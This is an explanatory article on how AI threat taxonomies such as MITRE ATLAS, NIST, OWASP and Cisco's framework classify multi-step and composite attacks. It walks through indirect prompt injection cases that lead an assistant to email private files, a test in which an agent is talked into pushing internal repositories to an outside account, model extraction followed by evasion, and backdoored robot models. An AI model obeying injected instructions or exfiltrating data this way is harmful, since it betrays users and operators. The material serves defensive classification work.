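# Representing multi-step and composite attacks in threat taxonomies for AI systems

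## How threat taxonomies for AI systems are organised

A threat taxonomy for AI systems sorts attacks on those systems into categories, usually in a hierarchy with broad classes of attack at the top and particular methods further down. Security organisations, standards bodies and companies have published many of these taxonomies since 2020. Defenders use them to name what attackers do, look for gaps in their defences and count incidents. A category normally covers one kind of action, but many attacks consist of several actions, at least one of which depends on another.

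A multi-step attack can fit several threat categories, each of which correctly describes one step. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers questions by searching a shared document store and can also send email. An attacker adds a document containing a hidden instruction to the store. Some days later, an employee asks a question that leads the assistant to retrieve the document. The assistant follows the instruction, gathers private data from the employee's files and emails it to the attacker. The person who manages the document store will probably call this data tampering, a language model specialist will call it prompt injection, and a privacy officer will call it a data leak.

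Attacks of this general kind work outside the laboratory. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), lists EchoLeak among the confirmed cases. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking anything.

### The systems and the basic attacks

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Developers often add retrieval, where the application searches a collection of documents and copies relevant passages into the model's input. They may also add tools, which are outside functions the model can call, such as an email service or a database query. An agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out a series of such actions with little human direction.

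All of this material reaches the model as a single run of text, the context, which Damianakis and Psounis write as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets text into u or d that the model treats as an authoritative instruction, and the response then breaks the developer's rules or departs from what the user intended. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types it into u. It is indirect when it arrives in d, as with the planted document, where the employee who triggers it has done nothing unusual.

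No one has a dependable remedy for prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis report that widely used models do not reliably separate instructions from data, and since late 2025 both OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly that defenders can contain the problem but not solve it. Containment largely means interrupting the steps that follow the injection, for example by blocking the outgoing email, so defenders need to know which steps follow from which.

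A jailbreak is easy to confuse with a prompt injection, and many attacks are both. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to get content that the model's makers trained it to refuse. Someone who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has carried out a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the attack overrides only the shop's instructions. If a model has no developer's instructions to override, an attack that gets forbidden content from it is only a jailbreak.

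The other basic attacks are older than today's chatbots. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. The best-known public case is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in a model's training data. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by querying it many times and training a substitute on the answers.

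The guide also describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to test them) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. They queried the model until they could build a working copy (extraction), searched the copy for inputs that it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests that it should have refused (evasion). So one of the earliest cases in the field was already a chain of attacks, in which the evasion relied on the copy obtained through extraction.

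### Tactics, techniques and procedures

The usual terms for classifying attackers' actions come from conventional computer security, where the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim. A technique is a general way of reaching that aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower variant. A procedure is the specific way someone carried out a technique or sub-technique on a given occasion.

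Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test that includes all of these levels. Testers from the security firm Mandiant told a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal repositories and push them to the outside account. The tactic is exfiltration, the removal of data. The technique is the abuse of the agent's legitimate permissions, and the procedure is the cover story, the token and the repository.

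MITRE organised ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) the same way. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its present name in 2021. Each column of the matrix is a tactic, with the techniques that serve it listed underneath. CyberDefenders counts fourteen tactics that come from ATT&CK and two that exist only in ATLAS. The first of these two, AI Model Access, covers the attacker's level of access to the model, from sending queries to a public interface up to holding its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The second, AI Attack Staging, covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or building a backdoor. MITRE also publishes mitigations and case studies of actual attacks with the techniques marked.

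ATLAS has grown fast. The table compares the September 2025 figures from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) with those for release 2026.05, which MITRE (2026) dates to 27 May. The later figures come from CyberDefenders, except the figure for mitigations, which comes from the certification body EC-Council.

| ATLAS | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | about 69 |
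| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

CyberDefenders gives a total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, and the figure of 69 sub-techniques comes from subtracting the 101 techniques from that total. EC-Council writes "170 techniques" without making this distinction. Comparing its figure with September's 66 techniques would suggest that the catalogue had more than doubled, but the number of techniques alone grew by about half.

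Part of ATLAS's growth came from a project between MITRE and sixteen companies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and identify agents and language models as the area of expansion. They also report that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a count is of little use without a release number. Since September 2025 MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence behind it. The grade "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so an entry in the matrix does not prove that a criminal has used it.

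ATLAS and ATT&CK overlap because an attack on a model often starts as an ordinary break-in. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) mixes labels from three MITRE catalogues, for office networks, industrial control systems and AI, because one incident typically runs through all three. The overlap grew in October 2026 when, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques to its main matrix, which now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. A Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among the additions. An analyst can therefore classify the assistant attack using either catalogue.

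### Why the columns are not a sequence

Read from left to right, the matrix gives a rough timeline of many intrusions, but not of all. CyberDefenders presents this order as the course of an attack from early reconnaissance to final impact, though its guide's own material shows why that does not hold as a rule.

The guide's list of ATLAS tactics puts Lateral Movement, the spread from one machine to another, after Exfiltration and just before Impact. Its diagram of a typical attack puts the same tactic near the beginning, before the attacker has reached the model. Both orders are possible, since an attacker may move through a network before stealing anything, afterwards, or both. The list also puts Persistence, which means keeping a foothold, several rows above AI Attack Staging. But the guide's example of Persistence is a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model, and an attacker has to build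 the backdoor first, which is part of AI Attack Staging.

The columns are a set of aims rather than a sequence of stages, and an attacker may skip most of them and return to some. A technique can serve more than one tactic, as *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points out, so a single action can appear in two columns. MITRE also redraws the columns when it finds a better division. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April records that it split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which added a column without any change in the stages of an attack. The ATLAS release a month later still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic. Analysts can find the order of events in a particular attack in an ATLAS case study, which lists the techniques in sequence.

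### Other ways to sort

Tactics are only one basis for a taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and complained that those from MITRE, NIST and OWASP share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 E2025 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks mainly by their circumstances. Its hierarchy covers the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). Such a scheme places data poisoning and membership inference far apart. Poisoning happens during training, and the attacker must be able to alter the training data. Membership inference compromises privacy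 and requires only a trained model that answers queries. The report also separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images.

NIST publishes its taxonomy as a document in successive editions, whereas ATLAS is a database updated through releases. The current NIST edition dates from March 2025. NIST's official publication page, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), records that the file was corrected that April and that another error, noted in June, is to be fixed in a future revision. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies still listed the same edition in May 2026, in its entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

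OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a ranked "Top 10" of risks for developers of applications that use language models, and another for developers of agentic applications. The lists have hardly any hierarchy. Prompt injection (LLM01) has ranked first in every edition of the language-model list since 2023. The entries also mix different kinds of problem. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection is an attack, sensitive information disclosure is a consequence, and excessive agency is a design fault in which a system has more powers than its job requires. The mixture hardly matters to a developer using the list as a checklist, but it is awkward for anyone who wants each attack to have exactly one place.

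*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), released in December 2025, has the most elaborate hierarchy of the four. It began with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Procedures form a fourth level, but Chang and colleagues do not count them because there are too many and they change too quickly. The framework also has 25 categories of harmful content, so that a tester can pair a method of attack with the kind of output it produces. The objectives take the place of tactics, but Chang and colleagues define them as ultimate goals rather than the immediate aim of one action. For example, the objective Goal Hijacking includes direct prompt injection as one of its four techniques.

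Cisco's framework assigns each technique to one objective and begins the technique's identifier with that objective's number. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and that techniques often support several objectives or serve as intermediate steps in chains. Detection Evasion, for example, is listed only under Supply Chain Compromise, though they say it helps with nearly every other objective. Their table comparing the framework with rival schemes calls for some caution. It gives their own framework a "yes" on all seven dimensions but gives ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, three months after MITRE had announced new agent-focused techniques.

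The schemes serve different purposes, so they reasonably classify the attack on the assistant in different ways. In ATLAS, it is several techniques under several tactics, perhaps Initial Access for the planted document, Execution for the injected instruction and Exfiltration for the email. In NIST's terms, it would be one indirect prompt injection against a deployed system, by an attacker who controls some of the data that the model reads and wants to breach privacy. A developer using OWASP's list would match it to three entries, and an analyst using Cisco's framework would have to file it under either the hijacked goal or the theft.

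### What the categories are for

These hierarchies lose the order of an attack's steps and the dependencies between them. This is a flaw only where it interferes with the tasks people use the hierarchies for, since nobody built them mainly to record how an attack unfolds.

The most basic of those jobs is naming techniques. Before ATLAS, researchers described attacks on machine learning in academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. With a stable identifier, an auditor in one firm and an engineer in another can be sure they mean the same technique. Vassilev and colleagues state a similar purpose for the NIST taxonomy, which is to establish a common language that later standards and practice guides can use.

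Checking coverage is a more demanding use of a taxonomy's categories. A security team goes through the list of techniques, marks those it could detect or block, and looks at what is left. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) does this for 333 ATT&CK techniques. It treats coverage as thin where ATT&CK lists two or fewer data sources for detecting a technique, and gives priority to techniques that are both common and hard to detect. Extending the check to AI relied partly on judgement, because MITRE publishes explicit cross-references to ATLAS for only 33 of the 333 techniques. The study states that it matched the rest by judgement at the level of tactics.

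A check of this kind can find gaps only within what the catalogue covers. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend catalogues of attackers' methods as one of three complementary approaches, but say these catalogues are limited because they deal only with adversaries. They would not cover the $50,000 bill in Help Net Security's headline, where an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, with no attacker involved.

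Label quality matters most when attacks are counted for statistics. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 attacks in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. The dataset carries the ATLAS name, but ATLAS had only 57 case studies in May 2026, so most of the 500 attacks cannot come from those case studies. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each attack was assigned to only one class. The assistant attack involves all three, so whoever entered it would have had to choose one class and leave out the other two.

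Contributors often leave incident reports unlabelled. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Its optional fields for several taxonomies include the type of harm, the attacker's intent and the phase of the life cycle. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill these in inconsistently and that most reports have only the basic details.

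## What a hierarchy of categories leaves out

The argument against filing a multi-step attack in a hierarchy has three premises:

1. A hierarchy gives each item one place.
2. A multi-step attack has parts that belong in several places.
3. One step can enable another, but the only link between categories in a hierarchy is "is a kind of" (indirect prompt injection is a kind of prompt injection).

If all three hold, filing the attack in a hierarchy loses some of its parts, the links between them, or both. All three need some qualification, and the one about links matters most.

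### Do the premises hold?

The rule that each item has only one place in a hierarchy is a convention about how people use it, and an analyst can still put two labels on the same attack. The rule is useful for statistics, because analysts count each attack once and the shares add up to 100%, but people who want to describe an attack have a reason to drop the rule.

Whether an attack belongs in several categories depends on whether the analyst files the whole attack or each action in it. A single action usually fits reasonably well in one category, as does each of the three steps in the attack on the company assistant. But filing the steps separately produces three entries with nothing to connect them.

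A taxonomist could instead create a category for the whole combination, but the number of possible combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. ATLAS had 101 techniques in May 2026, which gives 101 × 100 × 99 = 999,900 ordered sequences of three different techniques. Most of them will never occur, but someone would have to decide which ones deserve a category.

Adding "enables" links between the categories would show only that one kind of attack sometimes helps another, because whether one step enables another depends on the particular attack. In Microsoft's 2020 exercise, extracting a copy of the model enabled the later evasion, but an attacker who already has inputs that fool the model doesn't need a copy. A link from extraction to evasion could help someone plan defences, but it wouldn't tell an investigator what happened in a given case.

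The argument shows only that someone has to record the dependencies separately, so it gives no reason to stop using hierarchies to name the steps.

### How much the labels leave open

Suppose an analyst records that an attack involved data tampering, prompt injection and a data leak, with one step for each label. If the steps happened one after another, there are six possible orders.

Dependency is looser than order. One step depends on another if it could not have worked without it. No step can depend on itself, even through a loop. If the leak depends on the injection, which depends on the tampering, then the leak also depends on the tampering. These properties make dependency a strict partial order, and there are 19 possible strict partial orders on three labels.

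| Dependencies among the three steps | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three are independent | 1 |
| One step depends on one other, and the remaining step is separate | The injection needs the tampering | 6 |
| Two steps depend on the same step | The tampering and the leak both need the injection | 3 |
| One step depends on two independent steps | The leak needs both the tampering and the injection | 3 |
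| All three form a line | The leak needs the injection, which needs the tampering | 6 |
| **Total** | | **19** |

A multi-step attack has at least one dependency by definition, so 18 of the 19 partial orders on three labels remain. With four labels there are 24 total orders and 219 partial orders, and with five labels there are 4,231 partial orders.

These totals are only a rough guide to an analyst's uncertainty. The meaning of the labels makes some structures unlikely, but the count ignores steps that help without being necessary. It also ignores whether the last step in a line of three uses the first step's result directly or only through the middle step. Recording that difference would raise the total for three labels from 19 to 25.

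The missing information can affect which defence works. A second invented case, an inbox attack, provides a comparison with the planted-document attack. The attacker sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction. When the employee asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, the assistant follows the instruction, emailing private files to the attacker and overwriting a page in the shared document store with false bank details.

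Both attacks get the same three labels. In the planted-document attack, the leak depends on the injection, which depends on the tampering. In the inbox attack, the tampering and the leak both depend on the injection but not on each other.

Suppose the company holds every new or changed document for human review before the assistant can retrieve it. If the reviewers spot the hidden instruction, it never reaches the model and the planted-document attack fails. In the inbox attack, the reviewers may catch the false bank details, but the private files have already been stolen. A company that had suffered the inbox attack and looked only at the labels could easily choose the wrong defence. Blocking email to unknown addresses would prevent the theft in both cases.

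Timestamps also don't show whether one step depended on another. A log of the inbox attack might list the injection, then the overwriting, then the outgoing email. It would look the same if the overwriting had made the email possible, but the assistant could have sent the email first with the same result. An ATLAS case study that lists techniques in sequence has the same limitation unless its text explains what each step depended on.

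### How older taxonomies met the problem

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone attacked a language model. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) wanted a shared vocabulary for incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, a security response team. They list six properties of a satisfactory taxonomy. The first is that its categories are mutually exclusive, so putting an attack in one category rules out the rest. The categories should also cover every possibility, be clear, give the same result whoever applies them, be intuitive enough to win acceptance, and be useful. Howard and Longstaff did not expect any real taxonomy to have all six properties in full.

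Howard and Longstaff then checked earlier schemes against this list, including a set of 24 terms such as "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that does its damage when some condition is met). These terms overlap, since a virus may contain a logic bomb. Even if they didn't, an analyst would have to put a real attack under several terms because real attackers use several methods. Howard and Longstaff thought this made classification ambiguous and hard to repeat. They also objected that such lists don't show how different types of attack are related.

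Howard and Longstaff also complained that real attacks fit several categories of a 1994 taxonomy by Landwehr and colleagues, which sorts security flaws by how and when they entered a system and where they are in it. This is slightly unfair, because the taxonomy classifies flaws rather than attacks. Howard and Longstaff guessed that Landwehr and colleagues would respond by classifying only the individual parts of an attack, and conceded that the problem was "difficult, if not impossible, to eliminate".

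Their own answer was to define units of three sizes:

- An *event* is an action directed at a target, such as copying data.
- An *attack* is a series of steps in which someone uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, acts on a target and gets an unauthorised result.
- An *incident* is a group of attacks that belong together because of the attackers, their methods and objectives, the sites or the timing.

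Howard and Longstaff's diagram shows an attack as a path through five columns: tool, vulnerability, action, target and result. Two more columns list the attackers and their objectives, and a return arrow allows an incident to contain several attacks. Howard and Longstaff suggested that defenders could use the diagram to look for places to break the path, for example by patching a vulnerability or encrypting a file.

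An analyst using this scheme could describe the planted-document case as an incident containing two attacks. One row would record that someone modified data and corrupted information, and the other would record that someone copied data and disclosed information. This improves on a single label because each action is recorded with its own target and result. But the return arrow shows only that there was another attack. Neither row records that the planted document made the theft possible, so the rows would look the same if one person had vandalised the document store and stolen the files on two unrelated occasions.

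Howard and Longstaff also needed a convention to keep their categories of tool mutually exclusive in practice. One attack can involve several kinds of tool, because a toolkit contains scripts and an attacker has to enter a command to start it. They recorded only the highest category, here the toolkit, so the record omits the scripts and commands.

Hunt and Hansman (2005) designed their taxonomy for response teams that have to categorise a growing number of attacks every day. It has four dimensions: the attack vector (including the attack's main behaviour), the target, the vulnerability and the payload. Hansman (2003) had already set these out in a student report, *A Taxonomy of Network and Computer Attack Methodologies*. According to Simmons, Ellis and Shiva, Hunt and Hansman said that classifying blended attacks, which combine several methods, needed further work.

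The payload dimension probably helps a little, since an analyst can record what an attack delivered separately from how it arrived. Applegate and Stavrou also note that users can add dimensions to the scheme, but an extra dimension would describe the attack as a whole without dividing it into steps or connecting them.

### Several labels on one attack

The simplest reply to the argument is to give up exclusivity. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for security incident response teams, explicitly allows several classifications for one incident. It also strongly advises organisations to exchange only the main categories, because sharing the finer ones would cause confusion. Teams that follow this advice can record more of an incident's parts, but only in broad terms.

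Damianakis and Psounis defend giving a prompt injection more than one label. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six top-level classes, one for each way injected text can subvert a model's decisions. The classes do not overlap, but a real attack often uses several of them. Damianakis and Psounis treat this as a fact about attacks rather than a fault in how the classes are defined, which seems right, because one attack can combine distinct methods.

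Some evidence also supports using multiple labels. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them, recording the words that justified each label. They found that attacks usually combine several techniques but draw them from only a few of the six mechanisms, a pattern they could not have found by giving each attack one label.

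Multiple labels restore the missing parts and let researchers count which techniques occur together, but they don't restore the dependencies between those parts. When an attack spans several turns of a conversation, for example, Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately and leave the turn structure outside their taxonomy.

It can also be unclear what a second label means. In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen considered whether ATLAS could be used to classify vulnerabilities. They found that one vulnerability may enable several ATLAS attack techniques, so it is difficult to classify unambiguously unless the analyst duplicates the entry under each technique. They point out that duplication works against the purpose of a single taxonomy, which is to let everyone discuss the same thing in one place. As they acknowledge, MITRE did not design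 ATLAS to classify vulnerabilities, so the difficulty limits how it can be used but is not a design mistake.

The problem still affects anyone who connects flaws with attacks. Suppose a model obeys instructions in the documents it retrieves. An attacker could exploit this flaw to steal data or to give users false answers. If the flaw has a label for each, the labels mean an attacker could do either. Two labels on an attack normally mean the attacker did both, but they might also mean the analyst was unsure which label was correct. A list of labels looks the same in all three cases.

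### Separate dimensions in place of one tree

Another reply is to replace the tree with several independent questions and answer each one for every attack. This works well for the planted-document attack, because the three people who classified it differently were answering different questions. One named where the attack entered (the document store), another how it worked (prompt injection), and the third what it caused (the data leak). A record with a field for each question can hold all three answers.

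Some of the disagreement between existing taxonomies has the same explanation. Damianakis and Psounis list earlier schemes that sort attacks by the attacker's access to the model, the delivery channel, the stage of the attack, or the harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many of these criteria could be columns in one table.

Pispa and Halunen propose describing an AI vulnerability along three dimensions. The first is which phase of the life cycle it affects (development, training or deployment). The second is which qualities of a trustworthy system it undermines, such as accuracy, privacy or safety. The third is its possible effect, rated on a seven-step scale from a system that still works correctly to one that takes actions outside its intended limits under an attacker's direction.

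The lowest step of this scale is for flaws that have little or no effect on their own. Pispa and Halunen want people to keep watching these flaws in case another vulnerability makes them easier to exploit. None of the three dimensions has a place to record which other vulnerability such a flaw depends on.

Independent dimensions also work less well when two steps of an attack need different answers to the same question. In Microsoft's exercise, extraction and evasion are both answers to "how did the attack work?". Each field could allow several answers, but the record would then no longer show which answers belong together. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a different mechanism, target and result. If the analyst puts three values in each field, there are 3! = 6 ways to match the mechanisms with the targets and, for each of those, 6 ways to match them with the results, which makes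 36 possible sets of steps.

Giving each step its own row, as Howard and Longstaff gave each attack its own path, removes this confusion but still leaves out the dependencies between the steps.

### A main label and a path

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, try to keep one main label per attack without losing information about its other parts. Their August survey covers robots and other physical systems that use large AI models to perceive, plan or act. It separates an attack's mechanism from its attack surface, which they define as the earliest boundary where the attacker can act directly on information the system uses. They number twelve surfaces, from AS01 (the model, its data and its supply chain) to AS12 (the control of physical execution).

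Liu and colleagues write an attack as

A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

where B₀ is the first boundary that the attacker compromises, M is the mechanism, P = (B₁, …, Bₖ) is the path along which the effects spread, and E is the final effect. They recommend drawing attacks with several stages as chains from entry to consequence. One example begins with malicious text on an object near the robot:

AS04 environmental text → AS05 perception → AS08 plan → AS09 action → physical effect

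The camera reads the text correctly, but the model wrongly treats it as a command. The main label depends on where the attacker acted, so this attack is AS04, because the attacker acted on the robot's surroundings. Without this rule, an analyst might put nearly every attack under AS12, since so many end with a robot doing the wrong thing.

For difficult cases, Liu and colleagues provide twelve questions in a fixed order, and the first "yes" decides the main label. The order should make labels more consistent between analysts, which was one of Howard and Longstaff's aims. Liu and colleagues admit that analysts still need to use some judgement, especially when a single model handles everything from the camera image to the robot's movement.

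This is the most complete of the replies. It gives statisticians one label to count, keeps the mechanism separate, and shows a route through the system. However, the survey's own table of 58 attacks lists surface codes for each attack without marking the entry point or drawing the chain. Fifty-three of the attacks have two or more codes, and the average is about 2.6.

This affects one of the survey's main findings. Perception (AS05) and action interfaces (AS09) each appear in 29 of the 58 attacks, and Liu and colleagues conclude that research on attacks concentrates on these two surfaces. But AS09 is never an attack's only code. For example, RoboPAIR, a method for jailbreaking robots, is also coded for user instructions and task planning, and under the survey's rules its entry point is the user's instruction. The total of 29 therefore doesn't show how many attacks began at the action interface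 and how many reached it from elsewhere.

The chain notation also represents branching attacks poorly. Liu and colleagues designed it for robots, but it can describe the two office attacks fairly well. Retrieved documents and tool-call results both fall under AS03, so the planted-document attack and the inbox attack could have the same entry surface. Both attacks use indirect prompt injection and pass through planning to a tool call. Only the final effect differs, because the inbox attack damages a document as well as leaking data. Dividing AS03 more finely would separate the document store from the inbox, but a single path would still not show one injection leading to two independent results.

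Attacks whose causes meet are just as awkward. Liu and colleagues' other example is a robot whose model contains a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until it sees a particular visual trigger:

AS01 poisoned model → (visual trigger) AS05 perception → AS09 malicious action → AS12 effect

The malicious action needs both the backdoor and the trigger. The attacker could place the triggering object near the robot before or after the company installs the poisoned model, so neither depends on the other. Drawing the attack as a line makes the trigger look like a stage that the poisoning made possible. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by writing the trigger over the arrow and letting analysts record AS05 as a trigger surface. Their notation has no symbol for two independent conditions that must both hold, although a defender could stop the attack by removing either one.

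## The different ways in which attacks combine

The steps in these two attacks depend on each other in different ways. Their order doesn't matter for the backdoored robot, but the planted document has to be in the store before the assistant can retrieve it. A simple way to test how the steps depend on each other is to imagine the attack with one part missing.

| Relation | How the parts combine | With one part missing | AI example |
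|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One part brings about the conditions for the next | The next part fails, unless the attacker finds another way to it | A planted document leads to an injection, which leads to a leak |
| Composite | All the parts must hold together, in any order | The attack fails | A backdoored model and the trigger that activates it |
| Support attack | One attack makes another (the primary attack) more effective | The primary attack still works, but less well | Images altered to fool a model also help to show which images it learned from |
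| Decomposition attack | Each step looks harmless, and the steps do harm only together | The harm is incomplete | Someone asks many innocent questions and assembles the answers |

Chain, composite and support describe how the parts of an attack depend on one another. Decomposition partly describes how each step looks to an observer, so a decomposition attack can also be a chain or a composite. A single attack often contains more than one of these relations.

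### Chains and composites

The terms chain and composite come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses in software and hardware. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* calls a weakness "primary" if it directly creates the conditions that another weakness needs, and calls that other weakness "resultant". In MITRE's example, a program calculates how much memory to reserve. If the result is too large for the space that holds it, it wraps round to a small number (an integer overflow). The program then reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it (a buffer overflow).

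A composite creates a vulnerability only if all of its weaknesses are present at once. MITRE's example involves symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An attacker can use one to redirect a program to the wrong file, but only if the program uses a predictable file name, the permissions are too loose, and there is a brief gap in which the attacker can act. Fixing any one of these weaknesses stops the attack.

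Fixing the first weakness in a chain achieves less, because it closes only one route to the second. MITRE's list has at least eleven weaknesses that can lead directly to operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, so a programmer who prevents every integer overflow still has to guard against at least ten others.

The same attack on an AI system can be both a chain of actions and a composite of weaknesses. In the planted-document attack, the actions form a chain, and they rely on three weaknesses: outsiders can add to the document store, the model follows instructions in retrieved documents, and the assistant can both read private files and email strangers. None of these weaknesses causes another, and the company could stop the attack by fixing any one of them.

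Some weaknesses that MITRE mentions are hard to classify because they are not essential to a composite but change what it can do. For example, mishandling the NUL byte, a character that some software treats as the end of text, can let an attacker reach more files through a flaw in how a program handles file paths. A comparable weakness in an AI system would be giving an assistant permission to search the files of its user's colleagues. An attacker could steal the user's files without that permission, but with it could steal many people's files.

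MITRE's definitions don't quite settle whether every component of a composite must be necessary. In its glossary, MITRE writes that removing any component "eliminates or sharply reduces the risk". If removing a component only reduces the risk, the attack didn't strictly need it. The stricter reading, in which every component is necessary, is easier to apply and assures a defender that removing any one component stops the attack.

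It can be similarly unclear whether an attack is a chain. MITRE requires that an attacker be able to reach a chain's weaknesses consecutively, and Microsoft's 2020 exercise seems to meet this requirement. But with more effort, the team could perhaps have found the same inputs by trial and error on the real model, in which case extraction only made the evasion easier.

### Links in a catalogue

CWE shows that a catalogue can link its entries to one another while keeping each entry's place in the hierarchy. MITRE uses CanPrecede and CanFollow for the two directions of a chain, and Requires and RequiredBy for a composite and its components. Three chains are common enough to have their own entries. One is the overflow example, CWE-680, which MITRE's introduction misnumbers as CWE-690, a different chain.

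The relations can also nest. Cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, is a composite of four weaknesses in MITRE's list. It is also the second link in a chain, because a badly configured cookie can lead to it.

These links help explain some disagreements over labels. Two automated scanners may report different weaknesses in the same program, one finding the integer overflow and the other the buffer overflow. MITRE points out that both would be correct. Without the link, someone counting vulnerabilities could easily count this one twice.

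Like any link between categories, CanPrecede shows only that one weakness can lead to another, not that it did in a given case. The catalogue has little on AI so far. Only one entry in its list of chains has AI in the title, and it links insecure settings for a generative model's output (CWE-1434) to software that doesn't behave as specified (CWE-684).

MITRE has a separate catalogue for attacks, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC). According to MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2023), its entries have ChildOf and ParentOf links for levels of abstraction, and CanPrecede and CanFollow links for patterns in what MITRE calls a "chaining structure". Each entry can also list prerequisites, which are conditions the attack needs to succeed. These are written descriptions, so a program can't easily check whether one attack's result satisfies another's prerequisite.

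CAPEC has no counterpart to CWE's Requires link. A CAPEC entry can list several related weaknesses, but MITRE specifies that any one of them may be enough for the attack to succeed, whereas an attacker needs all the weaknesses listed in a CWE composite. Attack trees mark this difference with OR and AND. Copying a composite's components into a CAPEC entry's list would therefore wrongly imply that any one of them may be enough.

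Neither catalogue has a link to show that one attack makes another more effective. CAPEC's PeerOf link is for patterns that are similar in some way its other links don't cover, but it doesn't show that one pattern helps another. An analyst who wanted to record a support attack would have to use CanPrecede beyond its intended meaning or put the relationship in a note.

### Support attacks

Whether an attack is a support attack or an earlier link in a chain depends on how well the primary attack does without it. Let *a* be the primary attack's success rate without help and *b* its success rate with help. If the help is necessary, *a* is zero, whereas if it is only support, *a* is above zero and *b* is higher than *a*. When the attacker is guessing, the baseline is chance instead of zero, so an attack that guesses between two equally common answers has to beat 50%.

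The most systematic measurements come from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (a different Liu from the author of the robot survey). They studied four attacks on finished models that classify images:

- Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make the model give a wrong answer.
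- Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in the training data.
- Attribute inference finds out something about an image that the model was not meant to reveal, such as the ethnicity of a person in a photograph.
- Property inference estimates something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of men and women.

Liu and colleagues sort combinations by when the support attack helps the primary attack. It can help during preparation, before the primary attack begins. It can also supply extra information during execution, or correct the primary attack's results during evaluation. They tested four pairs of attacks on three model architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19) and three image datasets (CelebA, CIFAR10 and Places), and released their toolkit as CoAT.

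The table gives their accuracies for ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

| Primary attack | Support attack | Stage | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Property inference | Preparation | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Membership inference | Adversarial examples | Execution | 0.664 | 0.851 |
| Property inference | Adversarial examples | Execution | 0.890 | 0.960 |
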